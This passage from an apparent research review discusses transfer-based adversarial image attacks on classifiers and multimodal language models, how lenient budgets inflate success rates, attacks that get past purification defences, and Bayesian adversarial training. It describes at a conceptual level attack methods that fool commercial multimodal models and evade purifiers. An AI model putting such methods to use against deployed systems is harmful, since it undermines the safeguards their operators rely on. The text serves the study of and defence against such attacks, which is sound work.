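Differences in test conditions explain little of the gap between MaskBlock and BayAtk. BSR fools Inception-v3 on 90.8% of images in the benchmark and 90.9% in the BayAtk paper, where the surrogate is ResNet-152. Against the same model, MaskBlock reaches 41.9% and BayAtk 93.4%. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to think that MaskBlock, the 2022 attack, was weak, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2025 results for BayAtk.

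### When a lenient test overstates transfer

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) that the usual test, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, is too easy. The attack may distort the image so much that many models fail even if they share no weakness, and a high success rate would then reflect distortion rather than transfer.

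They propose stricter tests:

- Lower the budget to 4/255 for untargeted attacks.
- Require a chosen label when the budget is 16/255.
- Transfer between a standard and a robust model with the same architecture, to separate the effect of architecture from that of robust training.
- Count only images that every system under comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

They advise against combining the lower budget with a chosen label as a main test, because most attacks then score close to zero.

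FGSM's success rates in the benchmark give a rough idea of how much distortion alone matters, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16/255. It fools VGG-16 on 54.6% of images but ViT on only 11.9%. Distortion could therefore account for much of an attack's success on VGG-16, but OPS's 90.6% on ViT must come mostly from something else. Smoother perturbations may hide more of the object than FGSM's noise does, so this check is imperfect.

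Adversarial examples can still transfer under strict tests. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked classifiers behind several purifiers with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. They used PGD and averaged the gradient over the random noise of one surrogate purifier, as in Expectation over Transformation. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against other purifiers based on filtering, compression or diffusion. In the benchmark, BSR used four times that budget and reached 32.4% against diffusion purification.

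The two results are not directly comparable, because the purifier experiment changed only the purifier, so the attacker knew the victim's classifier exactly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that the shared classifier cannot explain the whole result, since examples crafted with weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers. That is a fair point, but the 80.4% still comes from an easier problem than attacking an unknown classifier. The result does suggest that a defender gains little from switching at random between similar purifiers.

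The benchmark paper also describes two practices that could make attacks look stronger than they are. Many researchers test adversarial images stored as floating-point numbers, although a real image file would round every colour value. Many also use older ResNet weights, which are less robust than the current ones.

### Multimodal models

Multimodal language models answer questions about images in free text, so they have no fixed list of labels. A targeted attack on them usually counts as successful if the model describes the content of an image the attacker chose instead of the image it was given. This is a looser requirement than producing one exact label out of 1,000, so the success rates are not comparable with those above.

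In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks on ten frontier commercial models of the time. Their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier attacks using the same surrogates. It beat the strongest earlier attack they tested by 11.6 percentage points on these models and by 10.2 points on 14 other widely used models. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably defend against the attack and sometimes made it more effective.

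Like the attacks on classifiers, this one averages over altered images and randomised versions of its surrogates. It also penalises differences between them, similar to how MEF favours neighbours with similar losses. But Nie and colleagues also changed which of the surrogates' internal features the attack uses, and they regard this as their main insight. The earlier attacks already used altered images and several surrogates. The 11.6-point lead therefore reflects the combined effect of all the changes and shouldn't be credited to averaging alone.

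High transfer between such different systems is not very surprising, because the surrogates are public image encoders trained to match pictures with captions, and multimodal models also learn to relate images to text. Robust training can reduce this transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples crafted on a standard encoder of this type transferred weakly to models with adversarially trained encoders, although robust encoders shared some weaknesses.

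### Averaging over attacks during training

A defender can choose a model by averaging over possible perturbations, much as the attacker chooses a perturbation by averaging over possible models. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* does this with an "adversarial channel", $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, the probability that an attacker turns image $x$ into $x'$ when the model has weights $\theta$. The channel can be Gaussian noise, a known attack with random settings, a mixture of several attacks or a trained generator.

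During training, each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ contributes its average probability of a correct answer after an attack:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big]$$

This is an ordinary Bayesian update, unlike BayAtk's prior. Standard adversarial training is the limiting case in which the channel always produces one worst-case attack and the defender keeps a single set of weights.

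An invented example shows how the average differs from the worst case. Each number is the probability of the true label under one of two possible settings of the weights.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Attack 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average if both attacks are equally likely | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average if attack 1 occurs nine times in ten | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Worst case | 0.10 | 0.50 |

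Worst-case training always selects B. The Bayesian average gives B only slightly more weight than A when the attacks are equally likely, though over 100 such images the ratio would grow to about 14,000 to one. If the defender expects attack 1 most of the time, the average gives more weight to A, which almost always fails against attack 2. An attacker who learns this can use attack 2.

The choice of channel therefore matters as much to the defender as the sampling distribution does to the attacker. The paper reports that training against a distribution of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack not used in training, which would reduce this risk. But the defender, unlike someone running a transfer attack, faces an opponent who can change tactics in response.

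The framework also treats test-time defences as averaging the model's predictions over the clean images that the received image could have come from. Purification uses a single best guess of the clean image instead of the average, and randomised smoothing follows from assuming a simple noise channel. Computing the full average requires the probability that an attack would turn a given clean image into the received one. Iterative attacks such as I-FGSM provide no formula for this probability, so the paper favours averaging during training, where the defender only has to generate attacks, not compute their probabilities.
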